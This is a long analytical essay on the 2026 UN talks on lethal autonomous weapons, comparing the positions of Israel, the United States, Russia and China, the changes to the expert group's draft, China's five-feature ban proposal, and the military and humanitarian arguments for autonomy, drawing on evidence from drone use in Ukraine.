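Israel gave the most detailed legal objections on 1 September. Its delegate said that existing humanitarian law was sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. Reuters attributed the same argument to Israel in November, but here an Israeli official made it in public. In Israel's view, human control helps a state comply with the law but is not itself a legal rule. Israel therefore held that the text should require a lawful result and let each state decide how to achieve it.

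For this reason, Israel wanted to delete a condition requiring people to determine, from an attack's expected effects, that it would be lawful. It feared that others would read this as requiring a human decision for each use, even though a state might already have built the necessary safeguards into the weapon. Pakistan disliked the condition for the opposite reason. It thought a government could make such a prediction in good faith and then claim to have met its duty, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards.

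States also disagreed over the order of the words in the draft's phrase "human judgment and control". Israel preferred "control and human judgment" because the original phrase suggested that people would keep controlling the weapon throughout its operation. Belgium and Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean control by a machine. They had some reason to worry, since Finland argued in the same debate that a weapon's own "self-control" could abort an attack. Belgium also reminded the group that the original phrase was already a concession, because Belgium and many others had wanted "meaningful human control".

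Other states besides the United States, Russia and Israel also complained that the rules went too far. Australia could not accept wording that made all the control measures compulsory in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as obligations that all had to be met together. Turkey, which opposes a binding treaty, objected to the use of "must" and "shall". The ICRC replied that the measures were already very general, with no maximum area or duration, for example, and that armed forces already used such measures with existing weapons.

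### What changed in the September text

The group began the week with a June draft and further suggestions that In den Bosch had circulated in August. He presented a revised draft on Thursday morning, 3 September. Brazil called it a "landing zone", and both Brazil and Switzerland warned against deleting anything more. On Friday evening he stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that let the group formally finish on 4 September. The meeting ended early the next morning, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

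The table compares the drafts with the adopted text, as In den Bosch and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Subject | In the drafts | In the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Mentioned | Removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Human role | "Human judgment and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
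| Performance | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | All four removed, but people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
| Ethics | Ethical considerations mentioned | Removed |

Human Rights Watch says the second change narrowed the reference from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The summary by In den Bosch is broader, and closer to what the United States had proposed. Norway had said the American wording seemed to mean much the same as the draft, since it would still include human rights law where that applies in war. The change therefore probably removed less than Human Rights Watch suggests.

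In den Bosch himself had removed another paragraph on Thursday. It had appeared in the December 2025 version, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). Under that paragraph, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the draft.

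The definition came out broader than Russia had wanted. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded shortly before the adoption that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. He said this also applied to "the manner of engagement", which suggests that the final wording mentions lethal force in some form. If so, the radar-homing munition is covered because it can kill, even if a particular strike destroys only equipment. The ship's gun is probably covered for the same reason. The drone that follows a marked vehicle is not covered. He also settled the dispute about groups. A particular formation that personnel have identified counts as a specific group, but a whole class such as tanks does not.

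### The Washington Post's account of the deletions

The Washington Post reported in September, citing Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, that the United States and Russia had removed provisions on human control from the text. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's account of the report, they removed requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, that ethics be taken into account, and that people check an algorithm's choice of targets before an attack.

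Human Rights Watch lists predictability and reliability among the deletions, together with explainability and traceability. Armenia was still welcoming the draft's safeguards on reliability on Thursday, so the deletions came late. The new requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects preserves part of the purpose of predictability and explainability. It does not replace reliability, since a crew may understand that its weapon often fails.

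Human Rights Watch also confirms that the reference to ethical considerations is gone. It helped found Stop Killer Robots, so it is not an independent source, but its account of the human role and the applicable law largely matches In den Bosch's.

The third loss is doubtful, at least as Rossiyskaya Gazeta describes it. A duty to check every target before the attack would have prohibited all autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without such a check. The June draft was much less strict and expressly did not require constant direct control. The newspaper may have meant the condition, which Israel wanted to delete, that people determine in advance whether an attack will be lawful. Human Rights Watch does not mention the loss of a target check and says the adopted text affirms the need for human control and judgement.

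The provision that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters also apparently survived. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep it. Israel wanted to weaken it, and the United States found it problematic in practice and in law. But a few hours before the adoption, Turkey was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on this subject. It read the paragraph as allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits that a human had authorised earlier.

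Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including those two. Van Rooijen also accused their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune (2026). None of these accounts links a particular deletion to a particular government. The United States formally approached at least six countries for support, but one diplomat saw this as a sign that it wanted an agreement.

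### The explanations the two governments gave

Russia's mission did not comment to Reuters on the late changes. In the meeting on Thursday, its delegate said only that some points needed "fine-tuning" to give the text its final balance. Russia probably opposed the words on performance because it considers such terms subjective, a complaint it made in its 2026 paper on military AI. In den Bosch acknowledged the same kind of objection on Thursday, saying that some delegations, which he did not name, did not see these as agreed terms in humanitarian law or as terms with a shared meaning.

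The American mission did not immediately answer Reuters either, but its delegates had explained their approach during the week. They described the remaining work as a technical exercise in stating legal principles accurately and making clear where the text described something else. They objected, for example, to a requirement that people be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", because humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits. They preferred to borrow from the Convention's protocol on mines and require deactivation, where feasible, once the weapon no longer served its military purpose.

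This explains why the reference to international law was narrowed, and perhaps why ethics was removed from a passage about legal duties, but not why "reliable" was dropped. By the Americans' own reasoning, the group could have kept reliability as good practice and stated that it was not a legal rule.

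## Where China stood

China has supported a legal ban on autonomous weapons in principle since at least 2018, and it did not reject binding limits in 2026. But the ban it supports would cover such a narrow class of weapons that it may not include any an army would want to buy.

China often appears among the opponents partly because it has stayed out of other agreements. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, groups it with Israel, Russia and the United States because all four refused to sign the declaration at the February summit in Spain. The declaration covered military AI in general, so China's refusal is weak evidence of its view of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

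### Reports from the conference

In a report carried by The Jerusalem Post on 21 November, Reuters blamed the weak outcome on "big arms-producing nations like the US, Russia and Israel". The Associated Press wrote in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that activists accused military powers "like Russia and the United States" of blocking stronger language. Løvold did not mention China in his account of the final days.

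China's absence from these lists does not prove that it supported a treaty, because the word "like" allows for other opponents. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian wrote before the conference that Russia, the United States and Israel, "among others", were resisting a timetable. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots counted about a dozen opponents but named only the same three to Edwards.

The Guardian's report of 21 November went further. As summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), it said that China, Iran, and European and NATO states "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". China was not among the six countries the Guardian named as resisting a new law and preferring a non-binding agreement, which were South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany.

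This is the most direct evidence of China's conduct that week, but it is imprecise. Four of the six countries that resisted a new law belong to NATO, so they seem to fall into both of the Guardian's groups. "Support or willingness" could mean that China campaigned for a protocol or only that it would not have blocked one. None of these reports quotes a Chinese delegate, so they do not show which is true.

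China also committed itself to very little by being willing to negotiate a protocol. It could have accepted the seven countries' mandate, which didn't name any weapon to prohibit, and then insisted on its own narrow ban.

China's conduct earlier in the year was similarly mixed. On 31 August it asked the expert group for a narrower definition, but on 4 September it did not block the report. In October it did not join the United States, Russia and Israel in voting against the General Assembly's resolution, and it had abstained on the previous year's. Those three governments consider existing law sufficient, while China has said for years that a new legal instrument could be useful.

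### A ban on weapons with five features

According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an essay on the GreaterWrong website, China proposed in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons by five features, while still endorsing a binding instrument. At the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, its arms control ambassador, Li Song, called for international rules on military AI. Li also said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported in *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

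The fullest version of the proposal is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), under which states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. This looks like the two-tier approach that most supporters of a treaty favour. China also suggested those supporters' favourite model, the protocol on blinding lasers.

The difference lies in which weapons count as unacceptable. China listed five features and proposed banning only weapons that have all of them. The third column of the table shows which of them the Harpy has. The Harpy is a radar-homing loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, and China bought some in the 1990s. The basic model is fire-and-forget, meaning its crew does not guide it after launch.

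| Feature | What China means by it | Does the Harpy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it | Yes, it carries an explosive warhead |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Probably, because the crew has no control after launch |
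| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for radar signals |
| Evolution | The weapon learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, it does not learn during its flight |

The ban would cover only weapons with all five features, and the Harpy lacks two. Even if engineers gave it software that kept learning in flight, it would remain exempt as long as it kept looking for radars. A manufacturer could also exempt a weapon by adding a way to call it off.

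The fourth feature excludes the most weapons from the category. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would be as dangerous to the army that launched it as to the enemy, so few commanders would want one. It would also already be illegal. The hypothetical munition that searched for tanks among 200 civilian vehicles would not qualify, even though about 30% of its attacks were mistakes, because it was designed to target tanks.

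The requirement that a weapon have all the features matters as much as the features themselves. Among lethal weapons that act without human intervention, the other three features can be present or absent in eight combinations. China's ban would cover one of these combinations, while a ban that required at least one of the three features would cover seven. These counts don't show how many real weapons fall into each group. The expert group's draft was closer to the broader approach. It listed separate grounds for prohibition, so an inherently indiscriminate weapon could be prohibited even if it could be stopped.

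China has confirmed that it means the features to apply together. In July 2022 Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. According to *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022), China replied that nobody could single out one feature because the five formed a package. China also wrote in its paper that the list is not exhaustive. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, a longer list makes the ban narrower.

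There is a fair argument for requiring some of the features together. Nearly every weapon is lethal, and an artillery shell can't be recalled once fired, so it would be absurd to ban every weapon that had any one of the features. But this does not explain why a weapon that kills indiscriminately must also be able to learn before states ban it.

### The weapons in between

China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter than its ban. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

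The basic Harpy does not seem to meet this standard, because its crew cannot suspend it in flight. It therefore fits neither of China's categories, "unacceptable" or "acceptable", and China does not explain what states should do with such weapons. Taken literally, the requirement would be harder to meet than the American one, under which people should be able to cancel an attack "to the extent feasible", because it would make no exception for a crew that lost contact with its drone through jamming.

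Gerald Mako, who also analysed Russia's position, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's scheme allows a weapon without all five features to use autonomy as long as human involvement is "appropriate". In practice, he writes, this is closer to a person supervising the weapon than approving each target. Mako also says that China insists on "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase. That phrase does not appear in the 2022 paper, though Chinese delegates may have used it in Geneva.

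The paper supports Mako's reading on one important point. China wanted each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons according to its "national situation", and proposed that governments exchange experience through case studies and workshops. Russia wants much the same for all autonomous weapons. China would put the ban on unacceptable weapons into a treaty, but leave most of the regulation of acceptable weapons, which include nearly all real ones, to national governments.

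Other governments would find it hard to check how China regulated its own weapons. China has been a party to Additional Protocol I since 1983, so Article 36 obliges it to review new weapons. But it does not publish detailed procedures for these reviews, as Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026). He sees the Communist Party's control over the arms industry as a theoretical advantage, because the Party could enforce the same legal standards from research to production. But he thinks the pressure to develop weapons quickly works against this.

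### "When the conditions are mature"

China has also attached a condition to its support for a treaty. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement supporting negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". A Chinese statement from 2024 used "ripe" instead of "mature". Mako takes both to mean that states must first agree on a definition and on the scope of the rules.

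China explained this order in the 2022 paper. It called the definition the key to any practical control measure and warned that broad discussions would produce more disagreement, since much of the technology also has civilian uses. China wanted states to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive ones, and between those aimed at equipment and those aimed at people. It also wanted to exclude drones that use autonomy only for reconnaissance, because these do not kill anyone. Most of these distinctions are sensible, and a treaty might need some of them.

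If negotiations must wait for an agreed definition, however, a single opponent of a treaty can block them indefinitely by withholding its consent. China's support therefore depends partly on Russia. The two countries agree that the talks should stay within the Convention. China calls it the most appropriate forum, and Russia told the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025 that moving the discussion elsewhere would be "counterproductive", according to the Lieber Institute.

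China's *Working paper* (2025), which it submitted to the parties' annual meeting that November, was more cautious than the ministry's statement a month earlier. China wanted the expert group to continue its discussions under the existing mandate and make substantive progress "as soon as possible". The paper did not mention a new binding instrument. China called on the parties to use the Review Conference to "decide on the way forward", but did not say what they should decide.

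The expert group's working definition of September 2026 met at least part of China's condition, although China could reasonably say that the scope of the rules remained open. If the Guardian's report is accurate, China no longer treated that open question as a reason to refuse a protocol in November, which would be a small change from its paper of the year before.

### A real opening or a free gesture

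One reason to take China at its word is that it accepts that a ban could take the form of a treaty. It has joined all five of the Convention's protocols and proposed a new ban modelled on one of them. It also invited other states to develop "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, which suggests that the five features were open to negotiation. States could also tighten a narrow protocol later, as they did with the Convention's protocol on mines in 1996.

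Mako is sceptical of China's stance, which he calls "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk" because the five-part test excludes many of the systems that China is developing. It lets Chinese diplomats speak for humanitarian principles while the armed forces keep their options open. In March 2026 he saw no reason to expect a marked change. He predicted that China would accept modest concessions on the wording about human judgement but nothing that challenged the status quo. China's consent to the September report fits that prediction better than its reported willingness to accept a protocol does, although a protocol limited to the five features would not challenge the status quo either.

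China's position would require it to give up little, but that does not prove bad faith. Many states that support a treaty have no advanced autonomous weapons, so they would also give up little. China, however, does develop such weapons, and its proposed test for which weapons to ban would not cover them.

The two readings can be reconciled. China would probably sign a treaty, but only the one it has described, because that treaty would require it to give up almost nothing. Supporters of binding rules could use this willingness to get negotiations started, but they would then have to argue with China about the treaty's content. China would clearly be shifting its position if it accepted that indiscriminate effects, or effects that people cannot control, are enough on their own to justify a ban. It had not done so in its contributions to the expert group through 2025, according to the Lieber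 Institute.

### The talks in Shenzhen

While delegates argued in Geneva, Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

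American officials described a more specific understanding about weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. The United States also said the leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, which falls short of agreeing on a rule, according to the Guardian article that Bot Mutiny summarised.

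The talks therefore produced a general Chinese phrase about AI and an American account of an unwritten agreement on military AI. Neither created a legal duty or changed what either government had to accept in Geneva. Because the two governments have no common text, each can also decide for itself what it agreed to.

Even if put in writing, Bessent's version would not necessarily restrict autonomous weapons, because a government could call a person's decision to launch a Harpy human involvement in a military decision. China's phrase could be stricter, because China had used it in its 2022 paper to describe weapons that people can suspend at any time.

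## The military advantages that states see in autonomy

China's five-part test would not restrict the Harpy, and armed forces have practical reasons to want weapons like it. An autonomous weapon can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. It can also react faster than a crew, let one operator direct many weapons, and keep soldiers further from danger. But in Geneva the opponents of binding rules spoke mostly about benefits for civilians, so outsiders have to infer many of the military reasons from what armed forces buy and use.

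### Stated advantages and inferred motives

Russia has made the most explicit recent claims. Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director in the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the UN Disarmament Commission in New York on 13 April 2026 that weapons using AI can carry out set tasks more effectively than a human operator and with fewer mistakes (Vorontsov, 2026). In September a Russian delegate told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that Russia saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons "already at this stage", according to the United Nations transcript. The only advantage the delegate described was less harm of the kind that humanitarian law tries to prevent. In the general debate, Russia also asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", and states' "legitimate defense interests", according to a second United Nations transcript.

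In August 2018, an unnamed Russian foreign ministry official told Kommersant that the technology did not yet have working models, and that existing law did not need adapting to weapons that did not exist. The article, as retold in The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports*, also mentioned a Russian interest in using such weapons against terrorists and to limit casualties. In 2026, Russia still opposed new rules, but now partly because it already saw benefits in the weapons.

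Israel has named military advantages more directly. *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, its earlier statement to the expert group, lists better precision, less collateral damage and lower risk to combatants and civilians. The United States similarly argued in 2020 that autonomy could help protect civilians. Neither the United States nor China named any military advantage in their speeches to the preparatory committee in September 2026.

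Observers have suggested other motives. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a campaigner's account of the expert group's March session, Varella (2026) linked the American refusal to accept the term "human control" to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that winter. The United States had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The link is plausible because the same government was resisting limits in both cases, but American delegates had objected to similar wording for years before that dispute.

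### Flying on when the link fails

A remotely piloted drone depends on signals from navigation satellites and on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone. An enemy can jam the link, and can block or falsify the satellite signals. The link also tends to fail near the ground, where hills and buildings block it, so the operator may lose the video in the last seconds before impact.

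Ukraine's defence ministry has described how its long-range drones get around both problems. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) summarises the process:

- During the flight, a camera films roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software compares them with satellite images stored on board. The drone works out its position from the match, without a satellite signal.
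- Near the target, the onboard computer takes over from manual guidance and analyses the surroundings.
- In the last phase, the software identifies military equipment in the video and adjusts the strike.

Only the last step raises the question that divided governments in Geneva, and only if the software picks the target itself. An army can therefore get much of the protection against jamming without letting software pick the target, if an operator sees the target before the link fails.

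Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables are another way to avoid jamming. A drone pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade told Euromaidan Press that he expected these drones to become more common, and called the AI targeting his unit had tested "still raw, unfinished tech". It worked badly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. But a cable adds weight, can snag, and is no use for a munition that flies 200 kilometres. The argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary is therefore strongest at long range, where an operator is also least likely to know what else is near the target.

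### Evidence from Ukraine

Ukraine has used self-guided drones on a larger scale than any army had before, but most published figures are estimates or come from people with a stake in the result.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, gave the best-known estimates. According to Breaking Defense (2025), which drew on Bondar's work, AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have such guidance, up from 0.5% the year before. Bondar inferred this goal because Ukraine had not published one.

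Breaking Defense concluded that killing power would rise at least twelvefold, which better guidance alone could not achieve. If half of a fixed number of drones become three times as likely to hit, total hits double (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If that half become four times as likely to hit, total hits increase by a factor of 2.5. For a twelvefold increase, Ukraine would also have to use about five or six times as many drones.

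Larger munitions followed in 2026. The Hornet, a one-way attack drone developed in the United States, has a range of more than 200 kilometres and an optical system that can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Citing one defence source, Janes (2026) reported on 2 September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, more cautiously described the weapons as homing in "semi-autonomously". It put their manufacturing cost in the thousands of dollars and reported that analysts had assessed 130 May strikes on Russian logistics vehicles.

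Dividing 130 by the number of launches does not give a hit rate, because the two figures cover different months, the 130 includes only one kind of target, and analysts miss strikes that nobody filmed. Still, launches are much easier to count than hits, and a large number of launches is little evidence of accuracy.

Long-range drones hit their targets much less often than Bondar's comparison might suggest. RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that 10–12% of Ukraine's long-range drones hit their designated targets, against 3–5% of the Shahed drones Russia sends at Ukraine. At those rates, Ukraine needs about eight to ten drones for each hit and Russia about 20 to 33.

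These numbers can be consistent with good guidance, because a drone has to reach the target area before it can use its final-approach software, and air defences shoot many down on the way. If only 15 of every 100 arrive, perfect guidance cannot raise the overall hit rate above 15%. The estimate of a three- or fourfold improvement was for drones with an autonomous final approach, mostly small ones that fly short distances.

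| Figure | Who gave it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four times as likely to hit | Breaking Defense | An estimate from early 2025, with no published test under equal conditions |
| More than 10,000 Hornets in three months | Janes, from one source | Counts launches |
| 130 strikes on logistics vehicles in May 2026 | RSIS, from analysts' assessments | Covers one type of target and only known strikes |
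| 10–12% of long-range drones hit | RBC-Ukraine, from unnamed sources | Mixes guidance with losses to air defence |

Crews may also choose when to use the better drones. The hit rate will overstate the software's effect if they save them for clear weather or parked vehicles, and understate it if they save them for heavily jammed areas. The evidence shows that self-guidance helps against jamming, but is too weak to establish how much.

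Observers disagree about how mature the technology is. Trench Art, an American newsletter on the war, judges that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem, and says it came into widespread use on small quadcopters in 2025 and on mid-range drones in 2026. The pilot from the 110th Brigade was far less impressed, though the article quoting him is undated and may describe an earlier generation of the technology. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI had taken over single functions, such as recognising or tracking a target, but usually not the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking one. Much of the Ukrainian evidence therefore concerns weapons that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover.

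### Reacting faster than a crew

Missile defence is the clearest case for leaving decisions to a machine. Suppose a ship detects six missiles 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. If a crew member needs ten seconds to check each missile and approve a shot, the ship can engage only five, and the sixth will get through even if every shot hits. Slower drones create the same problem when there are many of them. Thirty drones that appear five kilometres away and fly at 50 metres a second will arrive in 100 seconds, which leaves time for only ten approvals.

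A computer can assess all thirty at once, and the two-tier approach would allow this as long as the crew could switch it off. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to write an exception or a careful rule for air defence, but not to refuse rules for weapons that search for and attack vehicles on land.

The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects would work for a warship in open water. Read literally, however, it would prohibit an automatic gun that protects a power station in a city from a night attack by a hundred drones, even though the gun is there to save civilians. A government that faces such attacks has a strong case for asking negotiators to change the wording.

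Money matters as well as time. *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*, an article from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the price of an interceptor drone at $3,000 to $5,000 and that of a Shahed at up to $100,000 or more. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the interceptors succeed 68% of the time on average. If that rate applies to each launch, Ukraine spends about $4,400 to $7,400 on interceptors for every drone it brings down. Missiles cost far more, so an army that had only missiles would run out of money or missiles first. These figures include interceptors steered by pilots. Autonomy would mainly let an army launch many interceptors at once without a trained pilot for each.

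### More weapons for each operator and less danger for soldiers

A remotely piloted drone usually needs at least one pilot, so an army that wants a hundred drones in the air needs a hundred pilots. If the drones steer themselves, one person can supervise several. This appeals to any country short of soldiers, and Israel and Ukraine both have much smaller populations than their main adversaries.

Having one operator supervise more drones saves manpower but leaves less time for each decision. If an operator supervises 20 drones and each reports a possible target every five minutes, the operator has to make four decisions a minute, or one every 15 seconds. With 80 drones, the operator has less than four seconds for each. At some point the approval becomes a formality, and the commander may as well let the drones attack without it. An army can reduce the load by having several people share the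 decisions, but it then loses some of the manpower saving.

So far AI has saved the most labour in tasks other than operating weapons. CSIS found that in Ukraine it replaces 99% of the human work of analysing intercepted audio and text. No proposed rule on autonomous weapons would restrict this use, because the software does not attack anything.

Supporters of the technology also say that it reduces the risk to soldiers, as The Jerusalem Post reports. Nearly every weapon that works at a distance does this, and a drone pilot is already safer than a soldier who has to approach a tank on foot. Most of the protection comes from removing people from the vehicle, which remote control had already achieved. Autonomy adds some protection because a crew can launch a self-guided munition and leave at once, while a drone pilot has to stay within range and send out radio signals that an enemy can trace.

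### The claim that autonomy spares civilians

Russia, Israel and the United States have all said that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. Vorontsov, who gave the most detailed explanation, said that autonomous weapons can aim more precisely at military objects, make unintended strikes on civilians less likely, and reduce the harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental and physical condition, and moral and religious attitudes.

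Part of this argument is convincing. Tired or frightened people shoot too early and misread what they see, whereas a machine does not have to protect its own life and could wait longer before firing. A weapon that strikes within a metre of its aim point can also carry a smaller charge than one that lands within twenty metres. The reference to moral attitudes is much less reassuring. Software that removes the operator's attitudes removes the prejudice that can lead soldiers to kill civilians, but also the conscience that can lead them to refuse an unlawful order.

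"Precision" can mean hitting the chosen target or choosing the right one. Self-guidance has probably made drones in Ukraine better at hitting the chosen target, but a munition that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks could still hit a bus accurately. Neither Vorontsov's speech nor Israel's 2024 paper to the UN includes data on how often autonomous weapons choose the wrong target, or a comparison with human crews.

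Users and makers have given some reason for doubt. The pilot's complaint about moving vehicles concerns a basic task. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said early in 2026 that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", Varella reports, and that the oversight needed to protect civilians did not exist. Amodei was explaining why the company had refused a government demand, and was talking about the large general models of that time. The small image-recognition programs in most drones work differently and have to do much less, but they are also much less able to detect that something unusual is happening.

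OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to supply the Pentagon. Its contract reportedly says that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since American policy does not require a person to approve each attack, the clause may rule out very little.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. The bombing of the school in Minab is evidence that AI does not automatically make an attack more careful, but it does not establish the error rate of autonomous weapons.

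### When attacks become cheap

Autonomous weapons with a lower error rate could still kill more civilians if armies use them to attack more often. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks a month with crewed weapons, and 10% of them hit civilians by mistake. It then buys autonomous munitions with half the error rate. If it still makes 100 attacks, mistaken strikes fall from 10 to 5. If low prices lead it to make 400 attacks, they rise to 20. Mistaken strikes decrease only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of attacks grows.

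The second part of this calculation looks realistic. A commander can use a munition that costs a few thousand dollars on a single lorry, which would not have justified a million-dollar missile. Ukraine's use of more than 10,000 Hornets in a summer shows how quickly a cheap munition can spread. Cheap weapons can increase harm even without autonomy, as Russia's human-operated short-range drones have done in Ukraine. Autonomy would remove one remaining limit on their use, the number of trained pilots.

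But additional drone strikes may also replace attacks that would harm more civilians. If an army uses one guided munition where it would otherwise have fired fifty shells into a village, civilians are safer even if such munitions sometimes hit the wrong target. However, the hit rates that RBC-Ukraine reported imply that most long-range drones on both sides miss or are shot down, and these drones can still harm civilians where they land.

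To establish whether autonomy reduces civilian casualties, researchers would have to compare casualties for each military result, with and without autonomy, in similar places. The governments that claim this benefit have the best access to such data. Until they publish some, the benefit is a reasonable hope for certain weapons, such as those that attack radars or missiles, and unproven for weapons that search roads and towns.

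The claim that autonomy spares civilians is also a weaker argument against binding limits than its proponents suggest. If autonomy spares civilians only when the weapon is accurate and the setting is suitable, a rule requiring both would preserve that benefit. The two-tier approach would not stop an army from using a demonstrably safer weapon unless negotiators adopted limits as strict as the ICRC's.

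### Israel's case and its loitering munitions

Israel combines the humanitarian claim with a legal argument that closely fits its own weapons. In the 2024 paper, it wrote that autonomous weapons "may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations" and could help armed forces comply with the law. It argued that a weapon should be judged by where and how an army intends to use it and by what people contribute along the way, rather than by its capabilities alone. Israel also wrote that predictability and reliability are not rules of humanitarian law. In 2026, the expert group removed both words from its report.

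Israeli officials say that people exercise most of their judgement over autonomous weapons before launch. In *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, Segev (2019) told the expert group that the people who design, program, test and approve these weapons decide in advance how they will operate. Segev said the person who decides to use one is responsible for using it lawfully and should, if the law requires, restrict it to a certain perimeter or a limited time.

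This is a good description of how a crew controls a Harpy, which it cannot guide after launch. In 2026, Ireland proposed a rule that people must be able to act on a new decision during the attack. A Harpy would have difficulty meeting that rule. Israel has not said that it opposes the rule for this reason, but its position would protect the Harpy, and it accepts limits on area and time, the two that a Harpy's crew can set.

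In a later paper on military AI in general, Israel asked for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses and for staff to take "appropriate care". These commitments resemble those in the American Political Declaration, and each government would apply them itself.

In 2026 Israel spoke at length in the expert group but said little about what should follow the group's work. In September it told the preparatory committee that the group's report did not prejudge the nature of any instrument "and it should be viewed as such", a reminder that Israel had not agreed to a treaty. It was ready to continue the discussion under a future mandate. Any account of its reasons in November has to rely on these earlier statements and Reuters' summary.

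In *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the Israeli research institute INSS, Antebi (2018) noted that weapons able to apply lethal force without human intervention were increasingly widespread, and that a protocol might limit their development as well as their use. Israel had been making such weapons for decades by then.

Israel had also been selling them to China and other countries. Azerbaijan used a later model, the Harop, against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016 and 2020, and Pakistan said it had shot down Indian Harops in May 2025. Many of these attacks were probably not autonomous, because a Harop operator can watch the target on video, choose it and call off the attack. Buyers evidently want weapons that a person can control as well as autonomous ones.

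### Arms sales as a motive

Neither Reuters' report for The Jerusalem Post nor any official statement from Israel, the United States or Russia contains evidence that arms sales influenced their opposition to binding rules. The report's phrase "big arms-producing nations" seems to suggest that they wanted to protect their exports, but it only describes the countries.

France, Germany and Italy are also among the world's largest arms exporters, but all three joined the call for a strict negotiating mandate in October. India, one of the largest importers, asked the preparatory committee to avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies" and to leave legitimate research and development alone. If export income decided a government's position, France would have been expected to resist the mandate and India to support it. India's interest in access to the technology for its own forces better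 explains its request.

In early 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its contract safeguards by designating the company a "supply chain risk". This makes it unlikely that the US government was acting mainly for its suppliers, though other companies were willing to take the contract.

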